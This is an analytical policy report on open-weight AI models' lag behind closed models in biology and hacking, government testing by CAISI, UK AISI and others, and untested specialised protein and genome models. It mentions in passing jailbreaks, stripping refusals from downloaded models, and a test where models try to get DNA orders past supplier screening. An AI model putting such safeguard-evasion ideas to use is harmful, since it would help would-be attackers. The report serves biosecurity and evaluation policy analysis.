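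SecureBio's results put an upper limit on open models' VCT scores. SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with leading closed and open-weight models, and GPT-5.5 scored higher on the VCT than every other model it had tested, so as of April 2026 no open model in its records had matched GPT-5.5's 52%. The best open model could have been 2 points behind or 20. At the previous year's pace, a 2-point gap would be a lag of about three months, while an open model at o3's level would have been a year behind. SecureBio also runs a public dashboard that combines its tests into a single biology index, using the same method as Epoch's general index. Such an index can measure the lag in biology directly, without relying on estimates from hacking or mathematics.

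Even among one company's closed models, a model that is stronger overall doesn't always score higher on biology. On SecureBio's World Class Biology test, which covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, GPT-5.2 scored 56.2% and GPT-5.5, a newer and generally stronger model, scored 53.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored lower than its predecessor on this test and on a molecular biology test, but higher on the two tests about viruses and other pathogens.

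Refusals complicate these comparisons. SecureBio excludes the questions a model refuses from its score, and GPT-5.2 refused about 16% of World Class Biology. If those were the harder questions, its score is too high. In the most extreme case, Claude Opus 4 beat GPT-5.5 on a test about dangerous human pathogens, but only on the fewer than 10% of questions it answered. An open model that answers everything is scored on every question, so refusals can't raise its score.

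Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous the open model could become if a well-funded attacker modified it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it further on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. The resulting model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" level for biology. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model came close to the specially trained gpt-oss without that training.

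OpenAI had a commercial interest in finding gpt-oss safe enough to release, but its study is more informative than a test of an unmodified model, because few attackers could train a model as skillfully as OpenAI. The result implies that in August 2025 gpt-oss was more than three and a half months behind the closed frontier in biology, since o3 had come out in April. It also implies that open models were still below the level at which OpenAI had begun adding safeguards a few weeks earlier. The result doesn't apply to the much stronger open models of 2026.

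In a small, informal comparison from September, *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), the molecular biologist Joshua Quick graded AI-written research summaries on a harmless question: how a soap-like plant compound helps remove human cells from patients' samples. Kimi K3 and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 85%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. But the two open models were using their maximum effort setting and Opus 5 was not. At the same setting as Opus 5, Kimi K3 also scored 75%. One question and one grader can't establish a lag, but the result fits the small gaps in CAISI's science scores.

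Claude Opus 5.5 refused the question on biosecurity grounds. Refusals also affect how far open models trail in practice, because capability scores for closed models usually come from versions without filters, which the public can't get. One of SecureBio's tests requires a model to get a DNA order past the checks that suppliers run for dangerous sequences. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored 69.8%, but every version with the public safeguards refused every request. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and anyone who downloads a model can remove its remaining refusals. An open model that trails by six months in ability can therefore still give a would-be attacker more help than the newest closed model, unless the attacker can get around the closed model's safeguards.

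A model's high score also doesn't mean a person could use its answers. In the study of novices working at a computer, people with AI averaged about 28% on the VCT, well below what o3 scored alone. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, examines the gap between biosecurity tests and estimates of real-world risk. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test with 100 routine laboratory tasks, partly because existing tests use charts and images that scientists selected for papers. Everyday lab work also produces failed experiments and ambiguous images. A model's lag on the VCT is therefore a lag in answering practical questions, but its lag in giving useful help at the bench could be longer or shorter.

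### How soon the same ability runs on a home computer

The best open models are too big for home computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Compressed to four bits each, those parameters would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, as much as 44 top gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each.

Cost is much less of an obstacle, because people can rent computing power or pay a company that hosts the model. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.6. The September comparison of biology answers cost $4.59 in total.

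Smaller models need much less hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, then costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch warned that developers often tune small models to particular tests, so the practical lag may be somewhat longer. The lag is also probably longer in virology than in mathematics, because a small model has less room to store obscure facts, although a web search can supply some of them.

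On that estimate, a model running on a gaming computer could match GPT-5, released in August 2025, between February and August 2026. However, the figure is more than a year old and describes general tests. It matters for weapons risk mainly because people could run such a model privately, whereas a company that hosts a model could at least look for suspicious requests.

### When an equally capable open model was due

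If a company first treats a closed model as high-risk for biology at date T, and open models trail by L months, an equally capable open model should appear at T + L. CAISI's results provide two examples of this calculation, assuming the lag in biology is the same as the overall lag.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 treats the model as "High" in biological and chemical capability, as OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Open models have since matched two of these models overall: DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5 in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release, and GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 in June 2026, six months after GPT-5.2's release. By this measure, anyone has been able to download a model with the general ability of a "High" one since spring 2026.

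The table shows the same calculation for a range of lags. It also includes ChatGPT agent, the first model OpenAI treated as "High", and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released with wide restrictions on biology.

| Assumed lag | Basis for it | Equal of ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Equal of GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Equal of Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Epoch AI, average for 2026 | November 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
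| 6 months | CAISI, GLM-5.2 | January 2026 | June 2026 | December 2026 |
| 8 months | CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | March 2026 | August 2026 | February 2027 |
| 10 months | *How far behind are open models*, top of the range for private tests | May 2026 | October 2026 | April 2027 |
| 12 months | Epoch AI, top of the range for a gaming card | July 2026 | December 2026 | June 2027 |

Almost all the dates in the first two columns have passed. Open models would have to trail by more than 16 months in biology for none to match ChatGPT agent there by early December 2026. That is longer than any estimate for other subjects, and the science scores suggest that biology is one of the areas where open models are closer. Such a long lag seems unlikely, although SecureBio's ceiling doesn't rule it out.

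So the claim that the danger is concentrated in a few companies is probably out of date for the abilities that worried those companies in 2025. It is more accurate for the newest abilities, which only the leading companies' models have for about four to ten months.

The calculation gives the date when an equally capable model becomes available, not when an attack becomes feasible. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the leading models of mid-2025 gave novices no measurable advantage on the core tasks, and an open model of equal ability would presumably have helped them no more.

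A sudden advance at the frontier could also change the lag. UK AISI cautioned in July that it couldn't predict from its figures whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Releases since then have partly answered that question.

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in mid-July and later published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, using a slightly different set-up from CAISI's earlier test. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

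Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in September that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview had done about five months before. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Barry's outside estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, was similar, placing GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. In hacking, at least, an open model reproduced much of a large jump in capability after about the usual delay.

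Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 strengthen the conclusion about 2025-level biology, since they are unlikely to be worse at the subject than the models they replaced. But the published assessments of both are about hacking, so they don't show whether open models have caught up with 2026-level biology.

Developers can also widen the lag in one subject on purpose. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed hacking-related material from its training data and exercises while keeping general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A developer could try the same with virology, and its model might then trail the frontier by years in that subject while staying close to it overall.

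Moonshot planned to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro by 4 November, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). That date falls within the period when, by the shorter lag estimates, an open model should match Claude Fable 5. Running the VCT on K3.1 Pro and on Fable 5 without its filters would directly test whether this prediction holds for biology.

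## What governments have tested outside the agreements

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can test the model without anyone's permission. CAISI has done this several times. Since September 2025 it has published at least six assessments of models from Chinese developers that have no known agreement with it, one of them jointly with UK AISI. All six deal with hacking, and four also cover general ability. The five most recent do not measure how much a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

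| Model | Release | CAISI's report | Time between them | Subjects | Weapons-relevant biology or chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | January to August 2025 | September 2025 | About 6 weeks for V3.1, 8 months for R1 | Hacking, software, science, mathematics, censorship | None among the tests that CAISI's later reports refer back to |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days | Hacking, software, science, mathematics, censorship | No |
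| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | A month at most | Hacking, software, science, mathematics, abstract reasoning, cost | No |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days | General ability, hacking, hijacking of AI agents, safeguards | Willingness to answer biology questions, but not ability |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days | Hacking | No |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 34 days | Hacking | No |

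The science tests use general exam questions, which are a poor guide to weapons risk.

CAISI is fairly quick. NIST (2026) published the GLM-5.2 assessment nine days after CAISI finished it. CAISI also seems to choose models for their ability rather than their popularity. It judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, although the model had about a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 had in its own, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, and GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model anywhere. At least among Chinese models, a tester who followed the danger would make the same choices.

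The Kimi K3 test is unusual because it took place before the weights were public. Moonshot first offered the model as an online service and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI reported their results four days before that date, when Moonshot could still have changed its plans. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and that it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, but Moonshot still published the weights. The two institutes did not say how they got access or whether Moonshot helped. But many developers release a model as a service first, which gives governments a short period to test it without an agreement before anyone can download it.

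Other governments have tested open models. UK AISI published a comparison of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in July. Japan's AI Safety Institute published reports in October on its tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), a Japanese news story. Both institutes' tests covered only hacking.

Governments do test capable open models for hacking and general ability. Officials examined Moonshot's model within a week, which they would hardly have done if they ignored developers that lacked the standing of the five companies. For biology, the conclusion depends on one partial result and on how to interpret several missing ones.

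### What CAISI found out about GLM-5.2 and biology

The GLM-5.2 assessment contains the partial result. CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, and ran it on cloud servers it controlled. Z.ai did not have to consent, and it could not see the questions or alter the model during the tests. CAISI checked its setup by repeating two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, and it got the same scores.

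CAISI then put a private set of sensitive biology questions to GLM-5.2 and to several other Chinese and American models. GLM-5.2 complied much more often than the American models and gave more detailed answers, but it complied less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI also tried jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. Well-known jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

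Part of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models comes from filters. CAISI ran the American models with the filters in their public versions, including any for particular subjects, while GLM-5.2 had only its training to make it refuse. The comparison is still fair as a measure of what users get, but it is less useful for judging how hard Z.ai tried to train its model to refuse.

CAISI scored the answers in two ways. It used an AI model to judge whether each answer fully complied with the request. It also drew up a list of relevant keywords for each question and counted how many appeared in the answer. For example, if the list for a question about making cheese contained ten terms, an answer that used eight of them would score 80% for detail, even if it gave the wrong temperature and put the steps in the wrong order.

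CAISI says the biology benchmark "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy", so the result doesn't show whether GLM-5.2's answers would help anyone. A model that complies can easily give wrong answers, as the models in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial often did.

The result also understates how easily someone could misuse the model. CAISI calls its findings a lower bound because it did not test any version with the refusals removed. Someone determined enough to attempt a biological weapon could probably remove them or find a copy that someone else had altered. For that person, the quality of GLM-5.2's answers once it stops refusing matters far more than its refusal rate, and CAISI published no measurement of that quality.

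The same assessment covers both questions for hacking. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved writing attack code, allowed up to 300 turns on each, and found that the model never refused. In separate tests, CAISI ran the attack code to see how much of it worked. The equivalent for biology would be a virology test such as the VCT, with the refusals removed. CAISI may have run one but has not published the result.

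### Why there are no biology scores

One possible reason is that the findings are too dangerous to publish. If CAISI announced that a particular open model excelled at virology, it would tell potential attackers which one to download. But CAISI takes a similar risk with hacking. As Fasano and colleagues note, it publicly identified GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks. SecureBio also publishes virology scores for closed models without revealing the questions, so a score alone can't be very hazardous.

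A better argument for treating hacking and biology differently is that hacking results help defenders as well as attackers. Japan's institute proposes that companies use them to decide which software flaws to fix first, and a company can often install a fix within days. A hospital that learned of a model's high virology score could do very little about it. Publishing a biology result therefore has less benefit than publishing a hacking result, at roughly the same risk.

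Governments hold results they don't publish. UK AISI disclosed in July 2026 that it had run internal hacking tests on open-weight models released between January and September 2025. By the time the public learned how far those models trailed, they had been out for 10 to 18 months. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but only a handful have public reports. A November report on Chinese models from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has a classified annex, and the annex's title doesn't show whether it covers biology. According to the unclassified part, ordinary evaluations may miss some of the ways these models differ from others.

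If biology tests exist, CAISI is probably withholding the results as a rule rather than deciding case by case. If it had tested all five of the most recent models in the table and tossed a coin each time to decide whether to publish, the chance of all five results staying private would be about 3%. A rule against publishing biology scores would keep all five private. Because a single policy could explain all five gaps, they are not five separate signs of neglect.

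CAISI already had GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and a fixed set of questions is cheap to run, so a shortage of specialists explains little here. According to 日本時事新聞, running GLM-5.3 through all 41 tasks of a hacking test cost Japan's institute an estimated $679 and took about 74 hours of computing.

The Japanese test also shows that effort goes into making the test software work properly with the model. In the first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, far below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The evaluators found in the logs that the model had submitted nothing for marking in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that controlled how the test software handled the model's reasoning, then ran both models again. GLM-5.3 now scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37. Claude Opus 4.8, which the institute included for comparison, scored 5.22. CAISI's own figure for GLM-5.3 was higher,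 at about 9.8, because it counted the best of three attempts at each task.

An evaluator who had stopped at the first result would have reported that GLM-5.3 was harmless. A hurried biology test could lead to the same mistake, and a falsely reassuring score for an open model would be worse than no score. So a responsible test requires some engineers' time but not many virologists.

The way Kimi K3 was hosted may have been a more practical obstacle. UK AISI and CAISI wrote that it limited which hacking tests they could run. Evaluators also have a reason not to send secret questions about pathogens to a server someone else controls, since the owner could keep a copy. But hosting can't have been an obstacle once the weights were public, and the two institutes' report still covered only hacking when they updated it on 12 August.

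The best-documented reason is that hacking took priority. UK AISI selected GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because they were likely to be the best open-weight models at hacking. It says the advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 prompted international warnings. CAISI's two most recent assessments, of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, cover only hacking. Hacking is also easier to grade, because attack code either works or doesn't, while a laboratory plan can look convincing and still fail.

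Hacking can't be the whole explanation, because the gap existed before the alarm about hacking. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, a few months after three American companies had concluded that their newest models might be close to helping novices with weapons. It measured how often the model went along with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in four languages (about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English). The administration had asked for this kind of research on Chinese models in its AI Action Plan, so CAISI was probably following instructions rather than its own view of the danger. Even so, an agency concerned above all with weapons would have tried to include a virology test.

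Simple neglect doesn't fit well with what CAISI has done since. It wrote the biology questions and compared several models on them. It has also drafted guidance on how to evaluate uplift and is taking public comments on it until 22 February 2027, according to NIST. CAISI may want to settle its methods before it publishes any numbers, but the most likely explanation is that hacking came first and that CAISI withholds whatever biology results it has. The public record doesn't show how many such results exist, and there may be none.

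Outsiders could check some of this. Anyone with the VCT and enough computing power could run it on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 with their refusals removed. Low scores would make it hard to believe that officials were withholding an alarming result. High scores alone wouldn't show whether officials knew and were keeping quiet or didn't know. Congress could find out by asking CAISI how many open-weight models it has tested for biological weapons risk. CAISI could answer with a single number, which would be of no use to an attacker. Outsiders can partly check the staffing explanation against budgets and job advertisements. Unless internal records come out, nobody outside the agency can tell whether it deliberately put biology second or failed to think about it.

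Running the test matters because general scores might overstate or understate the danger. Kimi K3 did much better on general tests than on hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained the model on Claude's answers, as the White House science adviser has alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so few such answers would have been copied. Anthropic also filters dangerous biology, which would leave a copied model weaker at weapons work than expected from its science scores. Yet in Anthropic's own distillation experiments, copied models could still pick up dangerous biological abilities.

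The claim that capable open models go untested for biological weapons risk is therefore unresolved. Critics can fairly say that no government has published such a test of any of the leading Chinese models released since late 2025, but a government may have run one without publishing it.

### Western developers without an agreement

All the outside developers in the table are Chinese. As of early December 2026, NIST's news list for CAISI contained no assessment on any subject of a model from Meta, Amazon, Nvidia or Mistral. The only Western open-weight model in the Kimi K2 Thinking report is gpt-oss, which CAISI included for comparison. Its developer, OpenAI, has an agreement.

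That list covers only what the American centre publishes, so European officials may have tested these models without it appearing there. UK AISI's account of its internal tests in 2025 gives the models' release dates but not their names, and some of them could be Western. The European Union's AI Act also gives the European Commission the power to evaluate general-purpose models, and Mistral, as a French company, is an obvious candidate. It is unclear whether either body has tested any of the four companies' models for weapons risk.

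For open-weight models, ability may be enough to explain CAISI's choice. If GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model in June, a centre with time to test only one would pick it over any model from Mistral or Nvidia. This explanation is weaker for Amazon's closed models and Meta's Muse Spark. CAISI couldn't switch off their filters without help, but it could buy access and see what the public versions answer. It used commercial services in much the same way to reach the American models in its GLM-5.2 comparison.

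Politics is the other obvious influence. The administration sees Chinese models as rivals to American ones, and one stated purpose of CAISI's agreements is to follow international competition in AI. American officials can publish a critical report about a Chinese company without political trouble at home. A similar report about Meta would be much more awkward, especially while the government was trying to persuade the company to sign an agreement.

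These reports could protect the five companies even without private feedback. Chinese open-weight models are their cheapest competitors, and a customer who reads that GLM-5.2 answers more dangerous questions than American models may decide to stay with Claude or ChatGPT. But CAISI has also published findings that an agency trying to shield American companies would have left out. It reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, by as much as 53%, although it was up to 41% more expensive on others. It also called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model available, which was good publicity for Z.ai.

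Mistral and Nvidia may be worse off than Z.ai in this respect. The five companies with agreements get private advice from government experts, and the leading Chinese developers get a detailed public assessment that customers can read, favorable or not. Mistral and Nvidia are not known to have received either from CAISI. Their models might be assessed through government purchasing, since CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI models that federal agencies want to use. But an evaluation of whether a model suits office work is unlikely to include questions about viruses.

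## Small specialised biology models

More capable chatbots tend to cost more to train and come from bigger companies. When a government tests the biggest companies' chatbots, it is therefore hard to tell whether it chose them for their danger or for the companies behind them. Specialised biology models make these motives easier to tell apart, because a university group can build one that leads its field. A model trained only on protein data may also matter more for weapons risk than a far larger chatbot. A government that chose models only by danger would probably test at least a few specialised biology models.

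### What genome and protein models do

A genome or protein model learns from biological sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. DNA is a string of four chemical letters, and a protein is a chain of up to 20 kinds of building block. During training, the model repeatedly predicts missing parts of sequences, and so learns patterns produced by evolution, such as which changes a protein usually tolerates. Scientists can then use it to predict a mutation's effects or to propose a new protein for a medicine.

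The Arc Institute, a non-profit research centre in California, released the genome model Evo 2 in February 2025. The start-up EvolutionaryScale published the weights of a small version of its protein model, ESM3, but kept the largest version closed as a commercial product.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, researchers used protein models to predict how well variants of the virus would spread or escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines. Someone trying to make a virus more dangerous would want the same predictions. Melissa Hopkins, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a 2025 commentary from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, distinguishes this risk from that of chatbots, which mostly increase the number of people who could make a known weapon. Some biology models could also make the worst weapons more harmful,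 for instance by helping to create a pathogen that existing treatments can't stop.

These models take little compute to train by the standards of frontier AI. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and took about 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is about two-thirds of the estimate for DeepSeek-V3, less than a quarter of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk and about 2% of California's threshold. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts the largest training runs in biology at about a hundredth the size of frontier ones. Most biology models are much smaller than Evo 2, with tens of millions to a few billion parameters.

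Computing power is also a poor guide to which of these models matter. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its developers a share of a Nobel Prize, yet training it took only about 3 × 10²¹ operations, one 750th as many as Evo 2. Epoch AI thinks progress in the field depends more on good data than on computing power. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that reporting rules based on training compute may therefore miss the riskiest tools.

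The American government once tried to allow for this. As Peppin (2025) notes, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a lower compute threshold for models that learn mainly from biological sequences. Their developers would have had to report to the government above 10²³ operations instead of 10²⁶. Evo 2 used more than 20 times the lower threshold, but President Trump revoked the order a month before the model's release. AlphaFold 2 would have fallen far below even the lower threshold.

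### How many of them look dangerous

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, have tried to work out which biology tools deserve attention. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), they found 1,131 tools from 76 countries in eight categories, including protein engineering, genome design and vaccine design, and narrowed the list to 57 advanced tools from 24 countries. They rated each one on abilities that could help with misuse and on how mature and available it was, then combined the ratings into a single score.

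Thirteen of the 57 tools (23%) were rated red, which means the researchers recommend action. Another 15 (26%) were rated amber and need case-by-case follow-up, and the remaining 29 need no action for now. More than 60% of the red tools, or at least eight, are open source.

The index helps decide which tools to test, and a red rating isn't a test result. It also doesn't name the 57 tools, according to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues. Withholding the names is sensible, since a public list of the red-rated tools would show people who want to cause harm which ones to look for, but it means that outsiders can't check whether any government has examined them. Most of the 57 were less than 18 months old at the time of the study, so the ratings will date quickly. RAND is building a successor that it will update continuously, according to its *Risk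 Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. It will publish summaries and share the detailed assessments with trusted government users.

Epoch AI surveyed what developers do about the risk. It used AI models to filter about 34,000 papers and extract the details, which yielded 1,196 models released since about September 2024. Staff checked 72 prominent models by hand, along with every model that reported a safeguard. Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguard. The share was 95% among frontier chatbot models and 1.4% among the rest.

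Those percentages imply that about 17 of the specialised models had a safeguard. About six of the 17 were trained without dangerous sequences, as Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 were, and only about one filtered its output. Epoch AI's figures suggest that only about nine models other than the frontier chatbots were tested for dangerous abilities before release. One of these was Evo 2, and a scholar at the Johns Hopkins centre, not a government, provided its safety evaluation.

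The 1.4% figure sounds worse than it is, because many of these models do harmless work. A tool for designing better enzymes, for example, may not need a safeguard. Some developers may also have taken precautions that their papers don't mention. The share of the 13 red tools with safeguards would be more useful, but neither survey gives it. Even so, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a warning from researchers at six universities that developers often release new biology models without basic safety assessments, which the researchers said other parts of the life sciences wouldn't tolerate.

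### What governments have done

None of CAISI's published assessments covers a specialised biology model. The centre's parent agency has known about the issue since at least 2024, when it asked for advice on chemical and biological models. The Center for Health Security (2024) replied that there were very few public methods for testing them. Hopkins later urged CAISI to identify biology models to evaluate and to offer their developers help, though she thought the number that deserved it "currently would be very small". CSIS, a Washington think tank, recommends in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that CAISI test leading biological design tools, including non-commercial ones.

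People recommend that CAISI test small specialised biology models, which they wouldn't need to do if it were known to be testing them already. It may still be testing them in secret. The TRAINS Taskforce includes agencies with the right experts, and most of these models would run easily on a government computer.

UK AISI has come closer. In October 2026 it published two studies with outside researchers, including some from SecureBio. One of them, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), used protein models the researchers trained themselves. It found that leaving out viral data weakens a model's virus-related capabilities, but that the protection doesn't hold up well against deliberate tampering. Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 both rely on this kind of safeguard. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining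 data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) adds that some developers have cited it to justify releasing their weights.

The other study, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), found that leading general AI agents could rebuild some functions of published biology tools, though not clearly those of the most complex tool tested. Neither study measured how dangerous any released biology model is. That fits UK AISI's description of its chemical and biological team, in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), as working on risks "associated with frontier AI systems". But Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, wanted the government to deal with the biology tools themselves, and CLTR had asked the institute to assess those tools' risks.

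The British government is also setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in computing, model access and support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists the lab's first tasks as detecting outbreaks earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments, and testing models for danger isn't among them. But Basecamp Research, a small British company, will give the lab access to its biology models. Officials can evidently arrange access to specialised models they want to use, so they could probably arrange it for testing too.

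*Biological AI models* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, surveys the abilities, computing needs and practical readiness of 480 models, but it doesn't test them for weapons risk. The EU AI Act doesn't fill this gap, because its duty to assess biological risks falls on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, as GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains. A model that only handles proteins would normally fall outside that group, whatever its abilities.

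No government is publicly known to have tested a released biology model for weapons risk. Open-weight chatbots have had at least some government testing, since CAISI checked how readily GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions.

### Reasons for leaving them out

Defenders of the current focus can point out that these tools need expert users. A novice can ask a chatbot for help in plain English, but a protein model takes a sequence and returns another sequence or a set of scores. The user has to know what to ask for and whether the answer makes sense. Few people can do that, and most of them have no interest in building weapons.

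This argument is getting weaker because AI agents can increasingly operate the tools for people. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several of the leading developers set up, warns that agents may reduce the expertise a user needs. RAND has tested seven frontier agents on choosing suitable biology tools and on using two of them. If agents put these tools within a novice's reach, there is a good case for testing the agents first, and the leading agents come from the companies that governments already test. But a test can miss the danger if the tester gives the agent a weak biology tool, or none. Testers therefore have to test the tools as well, to find out which are the most capable.

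Design is also only one step towards a weapon. Someone still has to make the pathogen, keep it alive and test whether it behaves as the model predicted. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial suggests how hard that is even when the design already exists. Some dangerous pathogens also occur naturally and don't need to be designed. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), has separate parts on evaluating and governing biological AI tools, but most of its plan concerns other defences, such as screening DNA orders, spotting outbreaks and preparing to respond. Those defences work against a weapon regardless of which model, if any, helped to design it.

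The strength of this argument depends on how good design tools become. In 2025 the US National Academies concluded that no available AI tool could design a working new virus from scratch, partly because the necessary data didn't exist. Bettelheim and Owens report that a Stanford team announced an AI-designed synthetic virus in August 2026. A single success by specialists is far from a weapon, but an official who relied on the 2025 conclusion would now have to reconsider it.

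The lack of agreed tests is a more practical obstacle. Testers can't give the Virology Capabilities Test to a model that doesn't read English, or measure how often it refuses. The Center for Health Security notes that ESM3's developers instead adapted an existing measure of performance. One way to do this is to compare a model's predictions with laboratory results for viral proteins and for other proteins. A model that does well on other proteins but badly on viral ones probably offers less help with viruses. This kind of test is cheap and doesn't need a virologist to grade it, but officials can't tell from it what score is dangerous. Chatbot testers can at least compare a model with human experts, but no expert can make thousands of these protein predictions by eye.

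The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) points out that officials may not hear about the next leading biology tool until the paper on it is out, because it could come from any of a large number of universities and firms. By contrast, everyone knows which few companies are likely to build the next leading chatbot. CLTR also thinks too little is understood about how biology tools could contribute to an attack to rank them by danger, since different tools could help with different steps.

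That is a good argument against testing everything, but a weaker one against testing a few tools. The index that CLTR itself helped make narrowed 1,131 tools to 13. At CAISI's past rate of about two evaluations a month, testing 13 would take six or seven months, and probably less because these models are small. Many tools also share a base. Epoch AI counted 253 models that developers had adapted from an existing one, including 58 from the protein model ESM-2. By testing a widely used base model, officials would learn something about the models adapted from it, although further training can add abilities the base lacked.

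The earlier formula for the value of a test shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a specialised model has a 1% chance of revealing a new danger, a tenth of the figure for the closed frontier model, but that the harm would be 1,000 instead of 100. If the developer cooperates before release and a finding has an 80% chance of changing anything, the test's value is 8.0, the same as for the frontier model. After release and without the developer's help, the value falls to 0.5. Nobody has good estimates of the chance of revealing a new danger or the size of the harm, so a reasonable official could rank these models first or last. The chance that a finding changes anything could be low because academics who have never dealt with CAISI don't know whether it wants early access.

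### Prominence or protection

Critics can argue that governments choose which models to test by how prominent they are. In 2023, when chatbots were in the news, governments defined the job as testing frontier AI, and the report by Bengio and colleagues likewise covers only general-purpose AI. That definition excludes a small university model before anyone has asked how dangerous it is. Zakaria makes a related point that safety rules were designed for chatbots and rely on refusals and content filters, which don't suit a protein model.

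The critics are partly right. If officials were choosing purely by danger, someone in government should by now have published at least a method for testing small biology models. The lack of agreed tests is a poor excuse for an agency whose job includes developing them. CAISI has been working on other measures, including the chemistry benchmark that FedScoop reported in October. But given how uncertain the danger is, the gap seems to come more from a habit of thinking of AI as chatbots than from a decision to ignore a known threat.

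It is much weaker evidence that testing protects the five companies. Universities produce most of the models in Epoch AI's survey, and 58% come with free code for running them. A university group that gives its model away has no customers to lose to Anthropic or OpenAI, and a biologist who wants to predict the effect of a mutation wouldn't usually choose between Evo 2 and ChatGPT. An official who wanted to shield the five companies from competition would gain almost nothing by leaving Evo 2 untested, and would have a much stronger motive to do something about Kimi or GLM.

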